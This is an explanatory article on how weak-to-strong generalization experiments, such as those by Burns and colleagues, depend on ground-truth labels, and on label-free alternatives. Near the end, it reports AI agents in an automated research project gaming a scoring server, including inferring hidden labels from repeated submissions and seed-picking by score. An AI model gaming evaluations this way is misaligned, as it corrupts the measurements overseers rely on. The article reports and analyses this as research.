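# Validating weak-to-strong generalization without ground-truth labels

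## How the original experiments used correct answers

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model is trained on the flawed answers of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. AI safety researchers study it because they expect people to be in the weaker role eventually. Developers now steer language models largely by asking people to rate outputs and training the model towards the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. It may stop working once a model produces, for example, a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. OpenAI's announcement *Weak-to-strong generalization* (December 14, 2023) proposed an analogy that researchers can test today, in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model stands in for the system that the human cannot check.

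*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used tasks with known answers to measure whether the large model had outperformed the weaker model whose labels it was trained on. Nobody will have such answers for the tasks that motivate the research. The experiments used the known answers for more than the final scoring, and how much of the result would hold without them depends on where they were used.

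### The three models and the score

For each task Burns and colleagues trained three models:

1. **The weak supervisor.** They finetuned a small pretrained model (that is, trained it further on the task) on ground-truth labels, the correct answers. They then collected its predictions on examples it had not seen. These predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels.
2. **The strong student.** They finetuned a larger model on the weak labels.
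3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetuned the same large model on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy stands for what the model can do when supervision does not hold it back.

The score compares the accuracies of the three. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak accuracy).

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. With this 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR difference of 0.15 equals 3 points of accuracy.

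The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language datasets, covering areas such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap with naive finetuning, which is plain training on the weak labels. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap. Adding a confidence loss term to training raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student.

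All of these figures require ground truth. Measuring the student's and supervisor's accuracy requires correct answers on a test set, and building the ceiling also requires correct answers on a training set. The weak supervisor learned from correct answers too, but this doesn't weaken the analogy, since its training stands for whatever competence human raters bring with them. On a task that nobody can grade, researchers could not compute PGR or even train the ceiling model needed for its denominator.

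Researchers still use PGR as their working measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on the best earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models. Agents running on Claude then reached 0.97 after five more days.

### Developing methods with the answers at hand

Ground truth also guided the choice of methods. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues say that they evaluated students against ground truth "many times while iterating on methods". Such evaluations can show which methods don't help. Their appendix reports little or no improvement from dropout, stronger weight decay, restricted weight updates, noise added to the labels, averaged weights, rephrased inputs and several other methods, though they say they did not tune each one well.

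The methods that helped did so only in some settings. The confidence loss worked well on most language tasks, but with small students it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. Bootstrapping, which passes labels through a chain of increasingly capable intermediate models, improved results on chess, gave only small gains on language tasks and gave none on reward modeling. Reward modeling did improve with extra language-model training on the conversations with the human preferences removed. Without the correct answers, a researcher could not have used PGR to match the dozen or so candidate methods to tasks.

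As a precaution, the team tuned hyperparameters (the training settings a researcher has to choose) only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, so the strong GPT-4 results on language tasks do not come from repeated adjustment on GPT-4 itself. Holding these out guards against fitting the method to one model or dataset, but it does not show whether the same choices would suit a different kind of task where nobody could check them.

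Repeated scoring adds its own risk, which grows with the number of attempts. In a technical post on its automated researchers, Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the team had not anticipated. It says the main bottleneck is designing metrics that agents can improve without overfitting to them.

### Early stopping

Burns and colleagues did not use ground truth to decide when to end training in their main results. On the language tasks, they trained for two epochs (passes through the data) and used early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model from the step with the best validation score. That score measured how well the student matched the weak labels on held-out examples. They trained for a fixed five epochs on chess and one on reward modeling, without early stopping.

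Stopping training at the step with the best ground-truth accuracy was a separate diagnostic. The original paper calls this "cheating" and says it is not a valid method. It estimates how much accuracy the student reached during training but then lost, or that its reported score did not include.

| Setting | Stopping rule in the main results | Gain in PGR from stopping on ground truth |
|---|---|---|
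| Language tasks, naive finetuning | Best match to weak labels | 15 points over the end of training; 10 over stopping on weak labels |
| Language tasks, large gaps, naive finetuning | Best match to weak labels | 15 points over stopping on weak labels |
| Language tasks, large gaps, confidence loss | Best match to weak labels | About 5 points over stopping on weak labels |
| Reward modeling | None | About 5 points over the end of training |

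On the language tasks overall, stopping on weak labels therefore gained about 5 of the 15 available points. It could hardly have done much better, because its validation score rises when the model agrees with the supervisor, even on the supervisor's mistakes. The paper cautions that its best-step accuracies, which rely on ground truth, may be slightly overstated because the evaluations are noisy. The highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. For reward modeling, the paper reports a PGR of 30–40% when the extra language-model training is combined with ground-truth stopping, but no one could obtain that figure this way on a task without known answers.

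When the gap between supervisor and student was small, accuracy on reward modeling typically rose throughout training. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student sees each example only once in an epoch, so ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes individual training examples, doesn't readily explain the decline. But the student can learn the pattern in the supervisor's errors within that time. A small model tends to fail on the same kinds of question, so its wrong labels are partly predictable, and every new batch contains more errors of the same kind. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels perfectly would mean imitating the supervisor perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero.

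*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) explains why accuracy rises first in small image-style networks. The networks' inputs carry an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The weak model can use only the easy signal and guesses when the hard one appears alone. But it labels the mixed inputs correctly, and from these the student learns the hard signal too. The paper proves that, with plentiful data, the student reaches an early step at which it predicts the true label even for training examples the weak model got wrong. After that, the correctly labeled examples have little loss left and barely change the student, while the mislabeled ones still have a large loss and can come to dominate the updates.

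They observed the decline in simulation and explained it informally, without a proof. With a supervisor at 85.1% accuracy and 20,000 weak labels, the student reached nearly perfect accuracy and then got worse. With 2,000 labels, it ended above the supervisor without early stopping, and with 75, it never clearly outperformed the supervisor. Their runs lasted thousands of epochs, so they illustrate the mechanism of the decline better than the speed at which Burns and colleagues saw it happen.

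The pattern also appears in language models. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the smallest GPT-2 model supervise larger ones in judging which of two replies was more harmless. As they added epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, and the largest student dropped below its supervisor's 90.95%. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also reports that students slowly return towards the supervisor's error level under long finetuning. Stopping at the wrong step can therefore lower the student's accuracy, and the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) names stopping rules that need no ground truth as a promising direction.

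### The confidence loss and its settings

The confidence loss reduces the damage from weak errors, but it brings in new settings that somebody must choose. For a two-class task, let f(x) be the student's probability that the answer to input x is "yes", and f_w(x) the weak supervisor's. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x)).

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets the balance between the supervisor's label and this rounded prediction. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to training the student towards the single target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

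Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 0.3, the student puts it at 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. With no weight on the student's own answer (α = 0), the target is 0.3 and training pushes the student towards "no". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.825 and training reinforces the student's "yes". The target crosses the threshold at an α of about 0.29. A high α therefore helps when the student is right and the label is wrong, but it reinforces the error when the student is wrong. Burns and colleagues set the maximum α at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, and raised it from zero over the first fifth of training. They could not easily have chosen these values using the weak labels. A validation score based on those labels would tend to favor a small α, since any weight on the student's own answers loosens the fit to the supervisor.

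The team reset the threshold t for each batch so that exactly half of the examples were labeled "yes", which assumes that about half of the correct answers are "yes". This suited their data because they had balanced it. They dropped examples from any class that made up more than 55% of a dataset, and they kept equal numbers of right and wrong options from multiple-choice questions. Balancing the data this way also requires correct answers.

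On a task where one answer in ten is "yes", a batch of 32 would hold about three true cases, but the half-and-half rule would mark 16 as "yes", at least 13 of them wrongly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports negative results from confidence losses when the classes were highly unbalanced or the rebalancing step was left out. For unbalanced data, it recommends estimating the class shares from the weak supervisor's predictions. This is workable, but the estimate inherits any errors the supervisor makes about how common each answer is.

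### What agreement leaves undetermined

Student–supervisor agreement, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, can be measured without ground truth. Burns and colleagues found that under naive finetuning it was consistently high, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, some of the shared answers must be wrong, so the student is copying errors, but agreement alone does not show how accurate the student is.

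In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with two possible answers each, the weak supervisor gets 60 right and the strong ceiling is 80 right. The student agrees with the supervisor on 80 questions. On each of the other 20, either the student or the supervisor is right, but not both.

- If the student is right on all 20, its accuracy is 60 + 20 = 80%, and PGR is 1.
- If each is right on ten, the student's accuracy is 60%, and PGR is 0.
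- If the student is wrong on all 20, its accuracy is 60 − 20 = 40%, and PGR is −1.

So the same agreement of 80% fits complete success, no gain and serious harm. In general, on a two-class task,

student accuracy = weak accuracy + d · (2q − 1),

where d is the share of inputs on which the two disagree and q is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. Agreement fixes d and leaves q free. Weak accuracy is a further unknown on a task without answers; the example simply assumed it.

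Burns and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could measure the student's agreement with the supervisor separately on questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. They found that the confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the supervisor's mistakes, and that larger students copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did. Both findings are encouraging, but neither could have been obtained this way without ground truth.

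The paper lists some properties of good generalization that might be measurable without ground-truth labels, such as consistency between a model's answers, but it does not show that any of them can replace a test score. One question it leaves for later work is "Can we reliably estimate generalization error at test time without any labels?"

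## The view that measurements without labels can be enough

Researchers could plausibly tell a successful student from a failed one without any correct answers. The argument starts from the idea that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs from pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest that a model able to write complicated code should also represent internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the weak labels only have to point training towards the right concept.

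If measurements without labels can be enough to validate generalization, correct answers should differ from the supervisor's mistakes in ways those measurements can detect. Burns and colleagues argue that the desired answers should disagree with the supervisor where it is wrong, be consistent with one another, and be salient, meaning that the model represents the underlying concept prominently, so training can elicit it easily.

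### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Agreement of 80% between student and supervisor can accompany complete success or serious harm, as the earlier example showed. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which disagreement does guarantee improvement. They studied tasks with numerical answers and proved that

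student error ≤ weak error − misfit.

The student's error and the supervisor's error are both average squared distances from the correct answers. Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels, so anyone can compute it without ground truth. Under the theorem's conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

Suppose a student's representation treats two essays as equivalent, so the student must give both the same score. The supervisor scores them 2 and 6. The student fits these labels best by giving both a 4, and the misfit is (2² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 4. If both essays deserve a 5, the weak error is (3² + 1²) ÷ 2 = 5 and the student error is 1, which equals the weak error minus the misfit (5 − 4).

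The proof is geometric. Picture every possible set of predictions as a point in space. The sets of predictions that the student can produce form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the weak labels. Two assumptions then do the work:

- **The region is convex.** A straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
- **The student can represent the target.** The correct answers are themselves a point in the region.

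The student could therefore move in a straight line towards the truth without leaving the region. No step along that line can bring it closer to the weak labels, because it is already at the point in the region nearest to them. So the angle at the student, between the weak labels and the truth, is at least 90 degrees. In such a triangle the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two, which gives the bound.

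Training only a final linear layer on a fixed representation meets the convexity assumption. Finetuning a whole network generally doesn't, although the result roughly held in some small non-convex simulations. A second theorem covers a student that can only approximate the target and is trained on a limited number of weak labels, but it adds error terms.

The assumption about the target is harder to check. Suppose the two essays deserve a 2 and a 6. The weak labels, the student's predictions and the misfit of 4 stay the same, but the supervisor's error is now 0 and the student's is 4. Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulation by letting eight-layer networks supervise two-layer ones, and misfit then matched the accuracy lost. It also happened without a deliberate swap when they sharply cut the pretraining data. The larger network then learned the worse representation, and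 the nominally strong student got worse by about the misfit. A researcher who reads misfit as improvement therefore assumes that the student has the better representation of that particular task.

The bound also suggests a way to choose between students trained by different supervisors, which is to pick the student with the smallest weak error minus misfit. Charikar and colleagues tried this with eight supervisors on each of three datasets of molecular properties. The rule picked the most accurate student on two of the datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.00, when the best student's error was 3.84.

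Measuring the weak supervisor's error still requires ground-truth labels. But when all the students have the same supervisor, that error is the same for each of them, so we can choose between them without labels by taking the one with the largest misfit. This rule is only safe among students that meet the theorem's assumptions, since a student that answers at random also has a large misfit. The theorem does not cover choosing between stopping points or confidence-loss weights, because a student trained in those ways no longer fits the weak labels as closely as it can.

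The molecular results also depart from the simple bound. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was higher than the weak error minus the misfit. In five cases that difference was negative, so no squared error could have satisfied the bound. The extra terms in the second theorem were evidently too large to ignore, and measuring one of them requires labels because it depends on how closely the student can match the truth.

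*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their best results. Cross-entropy replaces squared error, and misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The theorem requires training that minimizes it with the student's prediction first, but ordinary finetuning puts the weak label first, so the theorem does not cover the naive finetuning in the original experiments.

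Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid the convexity assumption by training a weighted average of many output layers. The remaining error term shrinks as the number of layers grows. With about 100 layers, the gain closely followed the misfit on language and image datasets. The gain is a fall in cross-entropy, which usually accompanies higher accuracy but does not guarantee it.

### Predicting the outcome from internal representations

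Researchers can compute misfit only after training the student. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a measure that needs only the supervisor's and the student's internal representations of unlabeled inputs. They reason that a supervisor's mistakes come from patterns its representation cannot express, and that the student repeats such a mistake on new inputs only if its own representation can express it.

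Let P_w and P_s be matrices that project a list of labels onto the patterns that the weak and the strong model can learn. For n inputs with correct labels y, the average squared gap between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling model is then approximately

‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² ÷ n.

The term I − P_w keeps what the weak model misses, and P_s keeps the part of this that the student picks up. Xue and colleagues remove the correct labels from the formula by taking the worst case over all possible labels of a given size. This leaves the norm ‖P_s (I − P_w)‖, which depends only on the models and the inputs.

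One of their worked cases also shows that misfit has to be computed on held-out inputs if it is used as evidence. The supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, even though the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training. The student memorizes the supervisor's noise on the training inputs, but this has almost no effect on its predictions for new ones. Misfit is therefore close to zero on the training inputs, while on new inputs it is 0.24, equal to the student's full gain over the supervisor.

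Xue and colleagues tested the norm by fixing a student and varying its supervisor. They used 150 small transformers on molecular tasks, 22 text-embedding models on moral judgments, and 28 small language models supervising Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. In each setting they report a strong rank correlation between the norm and the student's test error. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the norm also predicted test error much better than model size did.

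The Qwen-7B experiments finetuned the whole model, which the theory does not cover. The researchers tuned the norm's settings for each dataset and reported the best result. Finding that result requires the students' true errors, so the worst correlation across the settings they tried, still around 0.6, is more relevant to someone without labels. That is high enough to help shortlist supervisors, but it does not show whether the student trained by the best of them is accurate, or even more accurate than its supervisor.

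The norm is also the same for any two sets of labels on the same inputs. If a student could learn to mark online comments for either toxicity or sexual explicitness, the norm cannot show which it learned.

### Consistency between answers

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, does without the weak supervisor altogether. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model, and then finetunes the model on them. The score for a set of labels is

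U = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the other labeled examples in its prompt. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model can recognize. Giving every example the same label would also score well, so the second term counts violations of simple logical rules. For instance, two different answers to a math problem cannot both be right, and response A cannot be both better and worse than response B. The search runs as follows:

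1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If it is lower, keep it only with some probability, which falls as the drop gets larger and the search goes on.
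5. Repeat from step 2.

The search occasionally accepts a worse score, which helps it recover from poor early labels. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. Wen and colleagues also set the weight α without validation labels, by starting at 50 and lowering it if the search was rejecting too many labels to make progress.

The table compares models finetuned on ICM's labels with models finetuned on external labels. It also includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that searches a model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores.

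| Task | ICM | External labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 53.0% |
| Predicting a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | Not reported |

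The gender task comes closest to the situation that motivates weak-to-strong research. The model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must pick the man's. Five human annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, so ICM drew out an ability that the humans lacked. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

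These results are impressive, and such a method would be useful for tasks whose answers we don't know. But researchers could tell that ICM reached 80% on the gender task only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Its labels could still have been coherent, but they would have reflected the model's own idea of quality.

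Consistency checks can prove that answers are wrong but not that they are right. If a model prefers A to B and also B to A, one of the two answers must be wrong. If a researcher asks about 100 pairs in both orders and finds 12 contradictions, at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong. If there are no contradictions, all 200 could still be wrong, because reversing every preference leaves the set just as consistent. On the gender task, for example, the human annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

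Mutual predictability rules out more of the options, but it favors whichever concept is easiest for the model to apply. That may or may not be the intended concept, depending on the task.

### Stress tests with competing concepts

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods, because truth is the most prominent feature in the data, correct and incorrect examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

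The researchers used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to compare prompting methods with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some methods used no labels. Others learned from an easy labeled task, such as judging whether one number is larger than another, in the hope that what they learned would carry over to harder material. The researchers kept the correct answers for scoring.

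Features more salient than truth can lower a method's accuracy. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two math solutions, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

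Another test used political statements whose truth was unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers of all but one method matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

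**Unbalanced examples.** The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy labeled data, which never used those sequences, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance was not always harmful. On math solutions, CCS did as well or better when every training example was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

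Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with statements of political values, which are neither true nor false. A good method would score the math solutions near the extremes and the value statements in the middle. The team measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the math. A share of 50% means that scores varied as much for the value statements as for the math. No method without task labels reached 60%, although some ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

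No technique performed reliably across the three challenges. Combining many probes helped in some cases. Ensembles built from the directions along which activations vary most were the only methods whose predictions did not track political leaning over factual accuracy. Adding easy labeled data to an unsupervised method also helped sometimes.

The study did not test weak-to-strong training, and it replaced ICM with a prompting method that needs less compute and was about as accurate in earlier work. So it does not refute the misfit bound or show that ICM would fail in the same cases. Weak labels might help by steering the student away from a salient but irrelevant feature. They would help less if the most salient alternative to the truth were what the supervisor believes. Burns and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem, because future models will probably represent human behavior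 prominently, which may make it easier for them to imitate human judgments, including the errors.

The results are a strong reason not to treat salience or consistency as sufficient evidence of truth. A method that tracks political leaning instead of truth can produce confident, coherent answers, and a researcher without labels would have little reason to suspect the error.

### Choosing settings without labels

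Even these disappointing figures were obtained with the help of correct answers. Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose which layer's activations to read, taking the layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified math data. An unsupervised probe also doesn't show which end of its direction means "true", so they picked the end that gave the higher AUROC. Without labels to settle the sign, the same probe could score 0.8 or 0.2. Wen and colleagues gave their CCS baseline a similar advantage by reporting its best accuracy across layers and both signs.

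A weak supervisor that is usually right could often determine the sign, because the correct end should agree with it more. Other settings are harder to choose. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tested choosing the setting at which a probe's predictions vary the most, which requires no labels on hard questions.

Their probes estimate how likely a language model is to answer correctly. When a probe is trained only on easy questions, almost all its examples are correct, confident answers, so it learns to predict success on every question. To give the probe examples of uncertainty, the researchers degraded the model during probe training, either by randomly switching off parts of it (dropout) or by making it partly unlearn the material. They used the variance rule to decide how much to degrade the model, then applied the probe to the original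 model.

The experiments tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The squared error of the probes' probability estimates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons with dropout and in 10 of 12 with unlearning, mostly because the probes became less overconfident. With dropout, the probes became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in half of the comparisons. The rule suits this problem because the original probe gave nearly the same prediction every time. For a weak-to-strong student, widely varying predictions could equally well reflect the supervisor's errors. The probes also still learned from easy questions with known answers.

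## The view that results on tasks with known answers will carry over

Researchers can also judge a method by testing it on other tasks that they can grade. They choose the training method and its settings on tasks with known answers, freeze them, check that the method still works on a fresh set of these tasks, and then rely on it where there are no known answers. Their confidence comes from the method's record, so they don't have to measure the student on the final task.

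A test against correct answers can expose any kind of error, including the confident, coherent errors that a consistency check misses. A good record also gives a rough estimate of the risk. For example, a frozen method that fails on one task in five has only a 4% chance of beating the supervisor on 14 out of 14 held-out tasks (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). But this calculation assumes that the next task comes from the same population as the 14, and a task that nobody can grade differs from them in at least that respect.

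The step to the new task may not have to be huge. Burns and colleagues want to use weak-to-strong methods on the first models capable of automating alignment research, then have those models work on aligning more capable ones. They suggest that the gap between supervisor and student might then be at most about four orders of magnitude of effective compute, compared with the seven their experiments covered.

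### Safeguards

Besides holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues propose three safeguards against misplaced confidence.

**Test setups closer to the real problem.** The GPT-4 models' pretraining data probably included questions much like the test questions, whereas the knowledge of a superhuman model may not appear in any text. The team therefore ran a version with images, in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised models pretrained on images without class labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, the better student's was 64.2% and that student's ceiling was 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. So weak-to-strong generalization does not depend on similar answers appearing in the student's pretraining data.

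The team lists its assumptions, for example that pretrained models are not already deceptive and that the concept people want to draw out, such as honesty, is natural to the model. It does not claim that these hold by default. Listing them makes it clear which results to recheck if one turns out to be false.

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers change an assumption, rerun the experiment and check how much the result changes. A result that changes little across many such tests is more likely to hold on a new task.

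None of this fully establishes that results will carry over to tasks without known answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers cannot directly measure generalization to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. The paper suggests either understanding generalization well enough to predict it or finding better ways to evaluate the task. In the meantime, researchers can measure how well results carry over between tasks that all have known answers.

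### From easy tasks to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization applies the same idea to training data. People label only the tasks they find easy, where their labels are reliable, and hope the trained model also does well on harder ones.

Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, which are rated by how people fare on them. They finetuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles well above the cutoff, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, and their average over the whole test set rose. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than the untuned model, and sometimes slightly worse. A researcher with answers only up to 1500 would have concluded that the method generalizes.

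Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a similar decline on six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten bins by difficulty and finetuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. The gains were usually largest in neighboring bins. They shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models became less accurate than they were before finetuning.

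These results may make oversight look harder than it is. For oversight, the gap that matters is between tasks that people can grade and tasks that they can't, and Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty mostly had little to do with difficulty for models, with a correlation of at most 0.56 on any benchmark. A question that is too hard for human graders may therefore be ordinary for the model. This could help explain why earlier work by Hase and colleagues, which used human measures among others, found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data. But the chess ratings were also human measures, and the gains did run out in chess.

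The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only plain supervised finetuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simpler problems improved results on harder ones with every method tested except plain supervised finetuning. A reinforcement learning method did best. *MetaLint* (2025) describes models that learned to spot violations of easy coding rules and were then tested on harder rules. Supervised finetuning taught them the output format, but the clear improvement in detection came from further training on preferences between answers.

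Easy-to-hard generalization can therefore work, and researchers can study when it does. But they still have to guess how much an ungradable task differs from the easy ones, and whether it differs only in difficulty. In the study of procedures, gains were close to zero or negative when the test presented a procedure in a different form.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open-source models, repeated the language experiments with a different pair of models. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion. The team stopped training the student at the step where it best predicted the weak labels on validation data. They used ground truth to train the supervisor and the ceiling model, and to score the finished models, but not to decide when to stop training.

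On four of the 25 datasets, all three models were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student outperformed its supervisor. This is good evidence that the basic effect carries over to other models.

The methods for strengthening the effect did not carry over nearly as well. EleutherAI tried relabeling the data with the trained student and then training a fresh copy on the new labels. They also tried two other loss functions, and tried dropping the examples whose weak labels were most suspicious according to a probe. None of these helped consistently. Only the confidence loss showed signs of a benefit, beating plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

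This is consistent with the large gains with GPT-4, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the confidence loss at roughly these model sizes. But it means a method's record with one pair of models is weak evidence of how much it will help another pair. EleutherAI concluded that even if a model happens to generalize as intended, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

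### Methods found by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gives a full account of the largest search for weak-to-strong methods so far, which is also the most informative test of this view. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 shared their findings and code as they worked on predicting which of two chat replies is better. They raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97, and the search cost about $18,000.

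The team removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspaces. But an agent could submit predictions to a remote server as often as it liked, and each time it received a PGR computed from the correct answers. A method found this way may have been selected using the labels, even if it uses none in training.

One successful method, with a PGR of 0.93, trained the student on weak labels and then adjusted it to give confident answers that did not depend on the order of the two replies. Neither step needs ground truth. The method also combined 16 training runs, discarded the most extreme predictions and gave little weight to examples where a probe disagreed with the supervisor. Without the scores, the agents could have proposed the same method but would have struggled to tell it apart from plausible ones that failed.

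Luck also inflates the best score when many methods are tested. If 100 methods are equally good and chance moves each measured PGR by about 0.04 (one standard deviation), the top scorer will appear about 0.10 better than it is. Luck of this size cannot explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes the winning score a poor estimate of what the method would achieve elsewhere.

Some agents went further and exploited the scoring system:

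- They trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
- They worked out some of the hidden labels from the way the score changed between submissions.
- On math and coding tasks, they found ways to get the answers without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct.

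Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions suppressed the behavior only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The math and coding shortcuts also kept working on test questions chosen to differ from the training data, by source in math and by difficulty in coding. So a held-out test set does not reveal a shortcut that it shares with the training data.

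### Testing the agents' methods elsewhere

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied two of the agents' ideas to math and coding tasks that had not been used to choose those ideas. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on coding.

The second idea relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained answers, which were much less accurate on coding than on math. This is a plausible explanation, but the team needed correct answers to find it. On a task without them, a researcher might not know whether the model's untrained answers were good enough. The team also let some settings be tuned for each new task, which made the test easier than if everything had been fixed in advance.

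The method was less successful in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, where it improved accuracy on a chat helpfulness dataset by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78.

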